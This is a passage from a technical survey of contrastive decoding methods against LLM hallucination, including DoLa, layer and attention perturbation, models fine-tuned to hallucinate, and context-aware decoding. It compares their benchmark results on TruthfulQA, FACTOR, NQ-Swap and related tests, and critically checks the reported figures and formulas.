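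| LLaMA-33B, MC1 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA-33B, MC2 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-33B, MC3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MC1 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MC2 | 49.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MC3 | 26.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 |

The four rules for choosing a layer give almost the same scores as one another on both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. All of them beat ordinary scoring by about four points on MC1. The gain evidently doesn't depend on one particular layer, which fits the earlier finding that LLaMA-7B gained nearly as much from a contrast with layer 0. DoLa's choice of layer also varies less than its design suggests. On LLaMA-7B, it picked layer 16, the lowest in its bucket, for over 80% of tokens on TruthfulQA.

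The rule for concentrated attention improved MC2 and MC3 on LLaMA-7B by about six points. One attention head used alone raised MC3 further, to 38.4%. Sakai and colleagues found that head by testing on TruthfulQA itself, so it would probably score lower on new questions. The head ranked first in three of five random subsets of 100 questions.

### Sharp and flat scores

To explain the mixed results, Sakai and colleagues propose that DoLa's scores single out one true answer, which helps MC1, while attention-based choice scores the true answers more evenly, which helps MC2 and MC3. Their evidence comes from LLaMA-33B, where the largest gains over DoLa were 0.1 points on MC2 and 0.3 on MC3. The average gap between the scores of the best true and best false answers was 14.8 with DoLa and 8.5 with the rule for spread attention. The standard deviation of the true answers' scores was 31.3 with DoLa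 and 17.5 with that rule.

Both numbers fell by about the same proportion, 43% and 44%. Multiplying all of DoLa's scores by 0.57 would have almost the same effect and would leave MC1 and MC3 unchanged, so flatness in this sense cannot explain a difference in either score. It can change MC2, sometimes misleadingly. If a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the only true answer and 0.90 to the only false one, halving the log-probabilities raises MC2 from 0.10 to 0.25, although the model still prefers the false answer.

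Scores on individual questions show that the ranking did change. Under MC1, both methods were right on 150 questions, DoLa alone on 111 and the attention rule alone on 87. Changing the layer therefore changed the result on 198 of the 817 questions, but the net difference was only 24, which could be chance. If the contrast mainly brought out facts the model had learned, one would expect the same questions to benefit from both methods more often.

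The results for Gemma-2-2B are a stronger reason not to treat any one of these scores as a measure of factuality, because DoLa raised some and sharply lowered others. MC1 rose from 27.1% to 34.3% and MC3 from 22.0% to 31.1%, but MC2 fell from 42.6% to 3.0%, probably because of a numerical fault. DoLa also lowered accuracy on FACTOR, from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news. All three attention rules also caused large losses on FACTOR.

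### Disturbing attention at chosen layers

LayerCake, the method that Wu and colleagues compared with SLED, uses the layers to decide where to damage the model. It then contrasts the normal prediction with the damaged one. (Methods that mask whole attention heads do something similar, without regard to the type of token.)

Wu and colleagues sorted the tokens of each TruthfulQA question into punctuation (including the marker that opens every text), words that carry meaning, and function words such as "the". In LLaMA 2 7B, punctuation received most of the attention in layers 0 to 4, and meaningful words received more in layers 5 to 16. LayerCake blocks strong attention to punctuation in the early layers in one run, and attention to meaningful words in the middle layers in another. Disturbing attention in this way changed the model's answer to a question about Japan's most popular sport from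 "Baseball" to "Sumo".

For each disturbed run, the score is

score(i) = (1 + α) · log p(i) − log p_disturbed(i)

and the method averages the two scores. This takes two extra runs of the model for each token, whereas DoLa reuses a single run.

LayerCake raised MC1 by 3.5 points on LLaMA 2 7B, 4.3 on LLaMA 2 13B and 5.5 on LLaMA 3 8B. It also raised accuracy on FACTOR's expert questions by 3.8 to 8.1 points, while DoLa and SLED lowered it. On TriviaQA, it raised LLaMA 2 7B's score from 41.1% to 51.1%, an unusually large gain for a decoding method.

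The TriviaQA figure needs checking because Wu and colleagues label it "exact match", yet it is higher than the F1 score they report, 45.5%. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. An exact match always has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match rate if both use the same answers. The "exact match" figure may count any response that contains the answer, which would give longer responses an advantage.

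The choice of layers strongly affects MC1. Blocking attention to meaningful words in layers 5 to 16 gave an MC1 of 37.7%, compared with 34.2% for greedy decoding, but blocking it in layers 17 to 27 gave 29.5%. Adding the disturbed punctuation run left MC1 at 37.7%. Wu and colleagues compared the layer ranges on TruthfulQA, so the gains on that benchmark may partly reflect the choice of layers.

### Contrasting at only some tokens

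Most words in an answer state no fact, but contrasting layers can still disturb them. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a small decision rule that switches the contrast on or off at each token. Das and colleagues' trigger for extrapolation has a similar purpose but needs no training.

In one of its examples, the question is whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. Ordinary decoding and SLED both produced the correct statement that the games are for athletes with disabilities, followed by the wrong conclusion that he could not. The answer depends on Blue's disability, which the model either did not retrieve or did not use. Adjusting the words of the general statement would not correct such an error.

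### Other languages and encoder-decoder models

The early layers' predictions must also be comparable with the final layer's, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that this was a problem outside English. They skip some of the lower layers but still run the upper ones, so that the weaker prediction is in the right language. They report better reasoning in 11 languages, which is encouraging for the contrast but does not measure factual recall.

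The problem is different in encoder-decoder models, which process the prompt with one stack of layers and generate the reply with another. Each layer of the second stack uses the encoded prompt again, so predictions can change abruptly between layers. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) applied a weighted form of DoLa to four sizes of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model. They measured how often replies followed checkable instructions. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.9% on the smallest model and barely changed on Large. It fell from 26.4% to 23.0% on Base and from 28.8% to 25.3% on XL, the largest.

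Two replies show why the effect varied. One prompt required the word "lacking". At one point in the reply, the word ranked 5,585th at layer 8, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer, and the contrast moved it to first. Another prompt asked for a blog post ending with a set phrase. Without DoLa, FLAN-T5-XL wrote only the phrase, which passed the check; with DoLa, it wrote a short post and omitted the phrase. Sun and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layers already contained the instruction, so the contrast left it largely unchanged and strengthened the ordinary prose that the later layers had added.

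## Contrasting a model with a version made to hallucinate

A small amateur model or an early layer is weaker than the full model in many ways, so subtracting its scores amplifies differences in style and instruction-following as well as in knowledge. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried to build a contrast model whose weakness is mainly factual. They trained a version of a model to write fluent falsehoods and subtracted its scores from those of the original. Similar designs already existed for other purposes. For example, DExperts, described by Wang and colleagues, uses an "anti-expert" model to steer text away from toxic language.

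### Training on false answers

Induce-then-contrast decoding starts with false training text. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few examples and had it rewrite true statements as false ones that read equally well. For example, "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok" could become "ACL 2024 will be held in Singapore". For TruthfulQA, they used 10,000 questions with false answers from HaluEval, an existing dataset of hallucinations. For biographies, they used 3,500 false ones that ChatGPT generated.

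They then fine-tuned a model on this text in the usual way, by raising the probability of each target token given the prompt. The false answers have the same grammar and format as true ones, so the fine-tuned model should differ from the original mainly in factual accuracy.

During generation, both models receive the same text. A token's score is β times its log-probability under the original model, minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. With β = 2, this equals O'Brien and Lewis's weighted contrast with their β set to 1. The plausibility constraint applies as before.

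### Results on Llama 2

These are the TruthfulQA scores for Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model, with three contrast models. The last row gives the scores of a much larger model for comparison.

| Model and contrast | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat, no contrast | 37.6% | 54.6% | 28.1% |
| 7B Chat, against itself with a misleading prompt | 37.9% | 57.8% | 33.9% |
| 7B Chat, against the 7B base model | 41.8% | 60.4% | 34.4% |
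| 7B Chat, against a model trained on falsehoods | 46.3% | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| 70B Chat, no contrast | 37.7% | 59.0% | 29.8% |

The gain of 8.7 points on MC1 is about 71 of the 817 questions, too many to be due to chance. DoLa lowered the same model's MC1 to 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain, about 20 points, for Mistral-7B-Instruct. However, on Llama 2, contrasting with the ordinary base model, which had not been trained to state falsehoods, gave nearly half the gain. That contrast amplifies whatever instruction tuning changed.

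The improvement on biographies was smaller. The contrast raised the 7B model's FActScore from 63.8% to 66.3%, above the 70B model's 64.4%. But the 70B model answered 50.5% of the prompts, while the 7B model with the contrast answered only 36.1%. The 70B model also gave more correct facts per prompt. Multiplying the response rate, the number of facts per response and the score gives roughly 13.9 supported facts per prompt for the 70B model, 11.2 for the 7B model with the contrast and 10.9 for the 7B model without it.

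General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU went from 46.4% to 46.0%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 66.4% to 67.3%.

### When the contrast model makes a different error

The method assumes that the errors the contrast model is trained to make resemble the original model's own. In the Washington State example, the original model gives Seattle a probability of 0.50, Olympia 0.40, Spokane 0.06 and Tacoma 0.04, and the constraint excludes Tacoma. The table shows the results with β = 2 for three invented contrast models.

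| Contrast model | Its "Seattle" | Its "Olympia" | Its "Spokane" | Final "Seattle" | Final "Olympia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same error | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Makes another error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gives the right answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

If the original model gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia, the correct answer, 0.40, Olympia overtakes Seattle only when the contrast model rates Seattle more than (0.50/0.40)², or about 1.6, times as likely as Olympia. A contrast model that favours Spokane mainly penalises an answer that the original model was unlikely to give anyway. One that favours Olympia does harm by lowering the correct answer's score.

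The same can happen when the original model is right, as in the earlier example of Paris and Lyon. So fine-tuning on falsehoods has to make the model wrong about the questions users will ask, including many that the training data doesn't cover.

A direct test of whether the induced errors are useful would compare the two models' wrong answers question by question. In published work, researchers have mostly inferred this from a higher benchmark score instead. The same doubt arises for models that read images, where *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models Through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* argues that existing contrast methods struggle to induce the precise false tokens, which severely limits their benefit.

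### Misleading prompts

The easiest way to make a model hallucinate is to give it a bad prompt. O'Brien and Lewis collected wrong solutions to math problems from LLaMA-7B and put them in the prompt as worked examples. They then used the expert with this prompt as its own amateur. On GSM8K, this raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 51.0% to 52.0%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur raised it to 56.8%. Combining the two gave 54.7%, less than the small amateur achieved without the bad prompt.

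The likely reason is that the prompt didn't impair the model enough. Given wrong examples meant to make it fail, LLaMA-65B still solved 41.3% of the problems, compared with 51.2% with correct examples and 13.5% with no worked solutions. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that using a prompt to impair the model more might work better.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the misleading prompt was about as weak on MC1 as on GSM8K, even though GSM8K tests reasoning. It gained only two questions on MC1, but raised MC3 by nearly six points. Wang and colleagues also mention ROSE in their survey. It contrasts a normal prompt with a reversed one, though its aim is safety.

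### Masking retrieval heads

Another approach is to damage the model instead of retraining it. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) switched off "retrieval heads", the attention heads that copy information from earlier in the text. To find them, they hid a piece of information in a long document and counted how often each head helped to copy it out. They then set the outputs of the heads that did so most often to zero. This requires no answers labelled as true or false.

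The method combines the normal and masked predictions with the same formula as O'Brien and Lewis's weighted contrast, but sets the strength of the contrast at each token to the entropy of the normal prediction. In the Washington State example, the entropy is about 1.0, so the contrast is strong. When one token has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is below 0.1 and the contrast almost disappears. As with REAL sampling, though, entropy can be high only because many words would be acceptable.

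These are the results for two Llama 3 instruction-tuned models, first without and then with the entropy-controlled contrast. In NQ-Swap, each question comes with a document in which the correct answer has been replaced with a different one, and the replacement counts as correct.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6% → 66.1% | 76.1% → 79.8% |
| Consistency of summaries with their source | 47.6 → 66.1 | 61.3 → 65.5 |
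| TriviaQA | 56.6% → 56.4% | 74.8% → 74.8% |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 26.6% → 26.9% | 40.6% → 40.6% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.4% → 38.4% | 49.6% → 54.0% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 44.6% → 53.0% | 66.5% → 49.1% |

Answers followed the supplied documents much more closely, but recall without documents did not improve. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in recall are marginal and suggest that retrieval heads may matter there only for carrying information from the question to the answer. If masking these heads barely changes the model's prediction, contrasting the masked and original models has little effect. Masking more heads tended to lower recall scores.

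The open-ended answers to TruthfulQA changed mainly in how informative they were. For the 8B model, the share of informative answers rose from 64% to 74%, but the share of false answers also rose, from 19% to 21%. For the 70B model, the share of informative answers fell from 78% to 60%, while the share of truthful answers stayed at about 89%. Neither result is good evidence that the contrast brought out more knowledge.

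### Dispersing attention

Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *HICD*, object that researchers had not checked whether induced hallucinations were plausible or useful for a contrast. They also think that the choice of heads should depend on the task. They paired the questions of each task with right and wrong answers and measured how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's output. The head's score is

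S = I_right − s · (I_right − I_wrong)

where I_right and I_wrong are its importance for right and wrong answers, and s is a setting.

According to the paper, this selects heads that contribute to right answers and avoids those that lead to wrong ones. But the formula equals (1 − s) · I_right + s · I_wrong. When s is between 0 and 1, importance to wrong answers also raises a head's score, so the paper's description holds only if s is negative.

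The method leaves the chosen heads switched on but makes them attend equally to every token so far. Each head then passes on an even mixture of those tokens, which lets irrelevant words influence the prediction. Finally, the method applies the same contrast as DeCoRe, but with a fixed strength.

This worked well when the answer depended on the supplied text. LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 78.3% to 84.3%, and Llama 3 8B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 58.7% to 72.6%. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA 2 7B's MC2 rose from 43.3% to 51.3%, but its MC1 fell from 28.5% to 24.0%, so the higher MC2 is poor evidence that the model made better factual choices. On FACTOR, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on news and 1.7 on Wikipedia.

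Damaging attention seems to cause the kind of error that occurs when a model misses information in its input. A model that has learned a false fact may still have normal attention, which would explain why both DeCoRe and HICD help more on tasks that supply a document than on tasks that require recalling facts.

### Inducing errors from true answers

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *DHI* ("diverse hallucination induction") that a model trained on specific falsehoods learns only those kinds of error. For example, a model trained to replace Bangkok with Singapore may learn to favour Singapore, when a useful contrast would also cover other wrong cities. They therefore train the contrast model to avoid true answers, without specifying what it should write instead.

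They took questions and correct answers from HaluEval and had GPT-4o expand each short answer into a full sentence. Without this step, nearly every token was one to avoid, and training collapsed. They then marked the answer's tokens in each sentence, and filtering left 9,196 examples. The new loss treats the marked tokens differently from the rest, and a change to the attention mask stops later tokens from attending to them. The contrast model should then write a normal sentence with an unpredictable error in one place.

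The paper is inconsistent about what the loss does. The text describes α as the strength of the pressure against correct answers. In the printed formula, however, the terms for a marked token add up to

−α · log P(correct token)

With α = 0.05, the best setting, the formula would still train the model to give the correct answer, but 20 times more weakly than it trains the other words. It is unclear from the paper which version the code uses.

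On TruthfulQA, DHI gave Llama 2 7B Chat an MC1 of 41.9%, an MC2 of 72.6% and an MC3 of 45.0%. Guo and colleagues report 40.5%, 69.7% and 41.3% for induce-then-contrast decoding, an older method. The difference in MC1 is about 11 questions, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues had published a much higher MC1 of 46.3% for the older method, so DHI leads on MC1 only if one uses Guo and colleagues' figure.

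The most informative test sets α = 0, so that on either reading of the loss, training does not push the contrast model away from correct answers. MC1 still rose from 37.6% to 39.5%, MC2 from 54.6% to 68.7% and MC3 from 28.1% to 41.2%. Most of the gain on MC2 and MC3, and a little under half of the gain on MC1, therefore did not require induced errors.

One explanation is that Guo and colleagues made the contrast model from the Llama 2 base model and subtracted it from the chat model. The contrast would then include everything that instruction tuning had changed. Zhang and colleagues reached an MC1 of 41.8%, almost the same as DHI, by using the base model as the contrast without fine-tuning it. If Zhang and colleagues also made their hallucinating model from the base model, as Guo and colleagues' description implies, training it on false data added about 4.5 points on MC1, not 8.7.

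DHI did better on biographies, with a FActScore of 68.1% and more facts per response. The same multiplication as before gives about 14.0 supported facts per prompt, roughly equal to the 70B model. But the paper says the contrast model for this test was trained on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had made false, so the result does not show that true answers are enough to train the contrast model.

### Information from the labels

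Someone who trains a contrast model on falsehoods has to know which statements are false. Suppose the original model gives Seattle and Olympia equal probabilities of being the capital of Washington. A contrast model trained on the sentence "Seattle is the capital of Washington" would lead the decoder to answer "Olympia". This would be correct, but the information would come from the person or program that labelled the sentence as false.

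Although HaluEval does not supply training answers to TruthfulQA this directly, it may teach the contrast model how false answers are usually phrased, the kind of clue that Chandak and colleagues' small model used. The gain from induce-then-contrast decoding therefore comes from both what the original model had learned and what the labels added, even though the original's weights never change. DHI needs labels too, because its training data marks where the correct answer is. HICD uses right and wrong answers to choose its heads, and sets the number of heads for each dataset by experiment.

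In tests by Gema and colleagues, inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's activations in directions learned from labeled TruthfulQA answers, raised Llama 3 8B's share of truthful and informative answers on that benchmark from 44.6% to 66.1%. It also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 56.6% to 48.4% and on PopQA from 26.6% to 15.6%. Induce-then-contrast decoding may not cause the same losses, because inference-time intervention is a different technique and was trained on TruthfulQA itself. But the results show that a model can improve greatly on TruthfulQA while getting worse at recalling facts.

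This effect can occur even when the contrast model is not trained on labelled answers. When Gema and colleagues used the ordinary 8B model as the amateur for Llama 3 70B, MC1 on TruthfulQA rose from 49.6% to 57.8%, while PopQA fell from 40.6% to 37.0%. One could isolate the value of the labels by training two contrast models on the same questions, one with false answers and one with true answers in the same style, and comparing them on both trivia and TruthfulQA. One could also train the original model directly on the true answers as a baseline. If that worked equally well, there would be little reason to run a second model for every token.

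## Amplifying a supplied document over the model's memory

Disturbing a model's attention mainly improved its use of supplied documents. Context-aware decoding pursues that goal directly, by contrasting a model's predictions with and without the document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that rely on their parametric knowledge even when a document contradicts it. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many the country has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", partly because its training data is out of date. (Some methods meant to improve recall have the opposite fault and make a model neglect its documents.)

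### From mutual information to logits

At each position, the method runs the model once with the document and once without it. Let p_D(i) be the probability of token i with the document and p_0(i) its probability without. The pointwise mutual information between the document and the token is the change in log-probability that the document causes:

PMI(i) = log p_D(i) − log p_0(i)

It is positive if the document makes the token more likely and zero if the document makes no difference. Context-aware decoding adds α times this quantity to the ordinary log-probability:

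score(i) = log p_D(i) + α · PMI(i) = (1 + α) · log p_D(i) − α · log p_0(i)

In each run, a token's logit differs from its log-probability by a constant that is the same for every token. The softmax ignores such constants, so the method can work with the logits:

z(i) = (1 + α) · z_D(i) − α · z_0(i)

Shi and colleagues' formula is O'Brien and Lewis's weighted contrast, with α in place of β and no plausibility constraint. The expert is the model with the document, and the amateur is the same model without it. Some image generators use the same formula to follow a prompt more closely.

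Suppose a model has learned that Argentina won two titles, and a document gives the number as three. The probabilities are invented, and the last column leaves out all other tokens. At α = 1, a token's weight is p_D squared divided by p_0.

| Token | Without the document | With the document | Weight at α = 1 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| "three" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.74 |

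The document more than doubles the probability of "three", but "two" still ranks first, so greedy decoding gives the outdated answer. The contrast puts "three" first, and any α above about 0.09 would do the same.

Suppose instead that Argentina had won only two titles and the document was wrong. The model's probabilities could be the same. Greedy decoding would then give the right answer, and the contrast would replace it with the document's error, at a probability of 0.74. No term in the formula depends on whether the document is true. For any two tokens, the contrast moves the odds further in whichever direction the document moved them.

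### Results on conflicts and summaries

Shi and colleagues tested the method on eight models from four families. For questions with conflicts, they used greedy decoding and α = 1. MemoTrap asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early", and the instruction plays the part of the document. NQ, or Natural Questions, pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages. NQ-Swap is the version with altered answers on which Gema and colleagues tested DeCoRe. These are the results for the larger model in each family, first without and then with the contrast:

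| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4% → 41.0% | 14.7% → 29.0% | 29.4% → 35.5% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1% → 57.3% | 16.1% → 36.8% | 22.8% → 32.1% |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8% → 50.6% | 9.6% → 37.7% | 23.8% → 34.0% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0% → 88.7% | 73.0% → 77.1% | 85.5% → 82.5% |

The base models gained the most. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model, already followed the altered passages 73% of the time. It gained little on those passages and lost three points on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to the model's instruction tuning, which included NQ.

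They also compared OPT models of seven sizes and report that the gains on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap grew with size, which they take as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. On NQ-Swap, however, the gain fell from 18.1 points to 14.3 between the two largest models, which have 13 billion and 30 billion parameters.

The experiments on news summaries used an α of 0.5. LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of consistency with the source article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on the CNN-DM dataset and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. FLAN-T5 11B gained 2.7 and 5.2 points on the same datasets. When summarizing an obituary of the Irish actor Lally, ordinary decoding called him a "Westminister actor" who had died aged 82, neither of which was in the article. Decoding with the contrast produced a sentence the article supported.

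The baseline for these summaries was top-p sampling at p = 0.9, so some of the gain could come from making the output less random. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with and without the contrast on Llama3-70B. The contrast lowered AlignScore, another measure of consistency with the source, from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN-DM and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum. The model and the measure both differ from those in the original experiment, but the gain's disappearance against a greedy baseline makes it weak evidence that the contrast itself helps.

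On TofuEval, where the model summarises one topic from a meeting or interview, the contrast did help, raising AlignScore from 76.7 to 83.9. On side topics, the score rose from 61.2 to 73.6, which would matter to a reader who wants a small detail from a long transcript. However, in the example that Wang and colleagues print, the output produced with the contrast contains a sentence copied from the transcript, followed by a made-up speech by a city manager.

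### When document and memory agree

The main objection to context-aware decoding is that a fixed α changes the output even when the document doesn't conflict with the model's memory. This happens because a document makes its own names and phrases more likely, as well as changing the probability of the answer. The contrast would have no effect at any α if the document left every probability unchanged, because all the ratios would then be one.

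For example, suppose the document and the model's memory both give the answer as two titles. Without the document, "two" has a probability of 0.80, and "Argentina", the first word of a sentence in the document, has a probability of 0.01. With the document, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.12. At α = 1, the weights are 0.90 for "two" and 1.44 for "Argentina", so the model starts copying the sentence instead of answering. Wang and colleagues show a real case in which Llama3-70B, using the contrast, was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and described people who had climbed them.

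To measure the effect, they built NQ-Synth from 500 NQ questions. Llama3-70B answered each question from memory, and they put its answer into the passage so that document and memory agreed. Context-aware decoding lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 88.2% to 64.0%. The contrast reordered the 20 most probable tokens about as much on NQ-Synth as on NQ-Swap, with rank correlations to the original order of 0.57 and 0.56.

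The loss was even larger on TriviaQA with its supporting documents, where Llama3-8B fell from 85.7% to 40.2%. This was partly because α was set to 1, a value Shi and colleagues had chosen for cases where the document conflicts with the model's memory. Wang and colleagues therefore tuned α on 500 validation examples from each of five datasets, which raised the TriviaQA score to 79.6%. But on all five datasets, tuned context-aware decoding still scored below ordinary greedy decoding, which is equivalent to setting α to 0.

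### Setting the strength token by token

Three later methods try to apply the contrast only where it is needed. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of them, COIECD. It relies on the observation that a token's information content in natural text, −log p, tends to stay close to the entropy of the model's distribution. COIECD compares each token's information content when the model has the document with the entropy when it does not, and treats tokens outside a set band as a sign of conflict. With the recommended α of 1, these tokens get the full contrast and all others keep their ordinary scores.

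The printed formula is simpler than this description. It passes the difference between information content and entropy through a softmax. The entropy is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels, and the result depends only on the probabilities with the document. At the recommended settings, apart from some of the rarest tokens in the vocabulary, the contrast applies only if at least two tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability. The method therefore applies the contrast mainly when the model is undecided after reading the document, regardless of what it would have answered from memory.

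This works in both invented examples. With the document that gives three titles, "two" and "three" are almost equally likely, so COIECD applies the full contrast and selects "three". In the example of agreement, "Argentina" has less than a quarter of the probability of "two", and COIECD keeps the ordinary answer. But if the model still gave an outdated answer a probability of 0.90, COIECD would not change it.

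Yuan and colleagues sorted NQ questions by whether the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. On the conflicting questions, LLaMA2-13B's accuracy was 38.5% with ordinary decoding, 40.5% with a fixed contrast and 39.9% with COIECD. On the non-conflicting questions, the corresponding figures were 73.1%, 67.5% and 72.4%. COIECD avoided most of the loss in accuracy that the fixed contrast caused on non-conflicting questions, but its gain on conflicting ones was small.

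AdaCAD, by Wang and colleagues, sets α at each position to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. DoLa uses the same measure to choose a layer. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. Its peak value in each answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, where the documents conflict less with the model's memory, so the divergence rises with conflict. For long text, where the divergence starts low, AdaCAD keeps α at 0.3 or more.

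AdaCAD makes conservative adjustments. In the example where memory gives two titles and the document gives three, the divergence, which AdaCAD uses as α, is only about 0.05 if one treats the remaining probability as a single token. Changing the answer to "three" needs an α of 0.09, so "two" remains the most likely answer.

Wang and colleagues report that, for each of four base models, AdaCAD beats greedy decoding by an average of 2.2 to 2.7 points across six question datasets. Nearly all of this gain comes from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD gains 10 to 15 points. The average over the other five datasets changes by −0.3 to +0.7 points. On ordinary questions with reliable documents, AdaCAD's main benefit is that it does much less harm than a fixed α.

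Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals. The Rényi divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are, with more weight on improbable tokens than in AdaCAD. The entropy gap is the fall in uncertainty that the document brings, and "contextual peakedness" is the lead of the top token over the runner-up once the model has the document. From these, CoCoA computes a weight λ between 0 and 1 and blends the two distributions:

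q(i) ∝ p_0(i)^(1−λ) · p_D(i)^λ

They report excellent results. The table shows accuracy for Llama3-70B, with the CoCoA figures from Khandelwal and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues:

| Decoding method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

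CoCoA also raised the average faithfulness score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 75.9 to 79.5 on five sets of questions that need long answers, compared with 78.3 for AdaCAD. GPT-4o with greedy decoding scored 82.3.

However, these results are hard to explain from the method as printed. The printed formula for λ gives the document less weight as conflict increases, although the text describes the opposite. Since λ never exceeds 1, the blend also can't favour the document more than ordinary decoding does. Yet when Khandelwal and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 in one ablation, blending memory and document equally, Llama3-8B followed the altered passages of NQ-Swap more often than with greedy decoding (62.5% against 47.8%).

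Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, offer a likely explanation. CoCoA's public code adds a separate contrast term to the blend and keeps λ at 0.5 by default, which together equal context-aware decoding with a fixed α of 0.5. When Jiang and colleagues ran CoCoA on Llama2-13B, its scores on their benchmark were identical to those of the fixed contrast, though on three other models they were not. They also failed to reproduce the gains. On TriviaQA, CoCoA lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy from 54.4% to 39.0%, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues had reported a rise from 85.7% to 90.4%. The different starting accuracies show that the test conditions differed, but such a large drop where a gain was reported leaves the reported gains in doubt.

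### When the document may be wrong

All these methods assume that the document is more trustworthy than the model's memory. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that stronger reliance on outside text could amplify misleading content. Yuan and colleagues had already tested a milder problem, in which a search system supplies a passage that may not contain the answer. On questions that the model could not answer from memory, ordinary decoding got 16.8% right, the fixed contrast 16.2% and COIECD 16.8%. Filtering out the useless passages roughly doubled these figures, to 34.9%, 34.1% and 35.8%, while the choice of decoding method changed accuracy by less than two points.

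In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed replacing context-aware with "conflict-aware" decoding, which decides at each position whether to lean toward the document or toward memory. They place the existing methods on a single scale, which they call a power family:

q(i) ∝ p_0(i)^(1−τ) · p_D(i)^τ

At τ = 0, the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the document. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two, and values above 1 amplify the document's influence. Context-aware decoding sets τ to 1 + α, and AdaCAD sets it to 1 plus the divergence. With α = 1, COIECD uses τ = 1 for some tokens and τ = 2 for others.

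On this scale, the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with τ, from their value under memory at τ = 0 to their value with the document at τ = 1, and the same line continues beyond 1. If memory favours the right answer but the document leads the model to favour a wrong one, the preference switches somewhere between 0 and 1, and raising τ above 1 further strengthens the preference for the wrong answer.

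To test this, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact has three versions of a question, a document with the right answer and a copy with a wrong one. They first asked each model the questions without a document and kept only facts that it got right or wrong consistently. This gives three states, with 400 test items each:

- Correction: the memory is wrong and the document is right.
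- Resistance: the memory is right and the document is wrong.
- Agreement: both are right.

Their own method, adaptive regime routing, compares the model's confidence with and without the document. If the top token's probability is higher with the document, τ is 1 plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Otherwise it is 1 minus the divergence, which moves the answer back toward memory. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for two base models:

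| Decoding method | Llama3-8B, correction | Resistance | Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B, correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Greedy | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Adaptive routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

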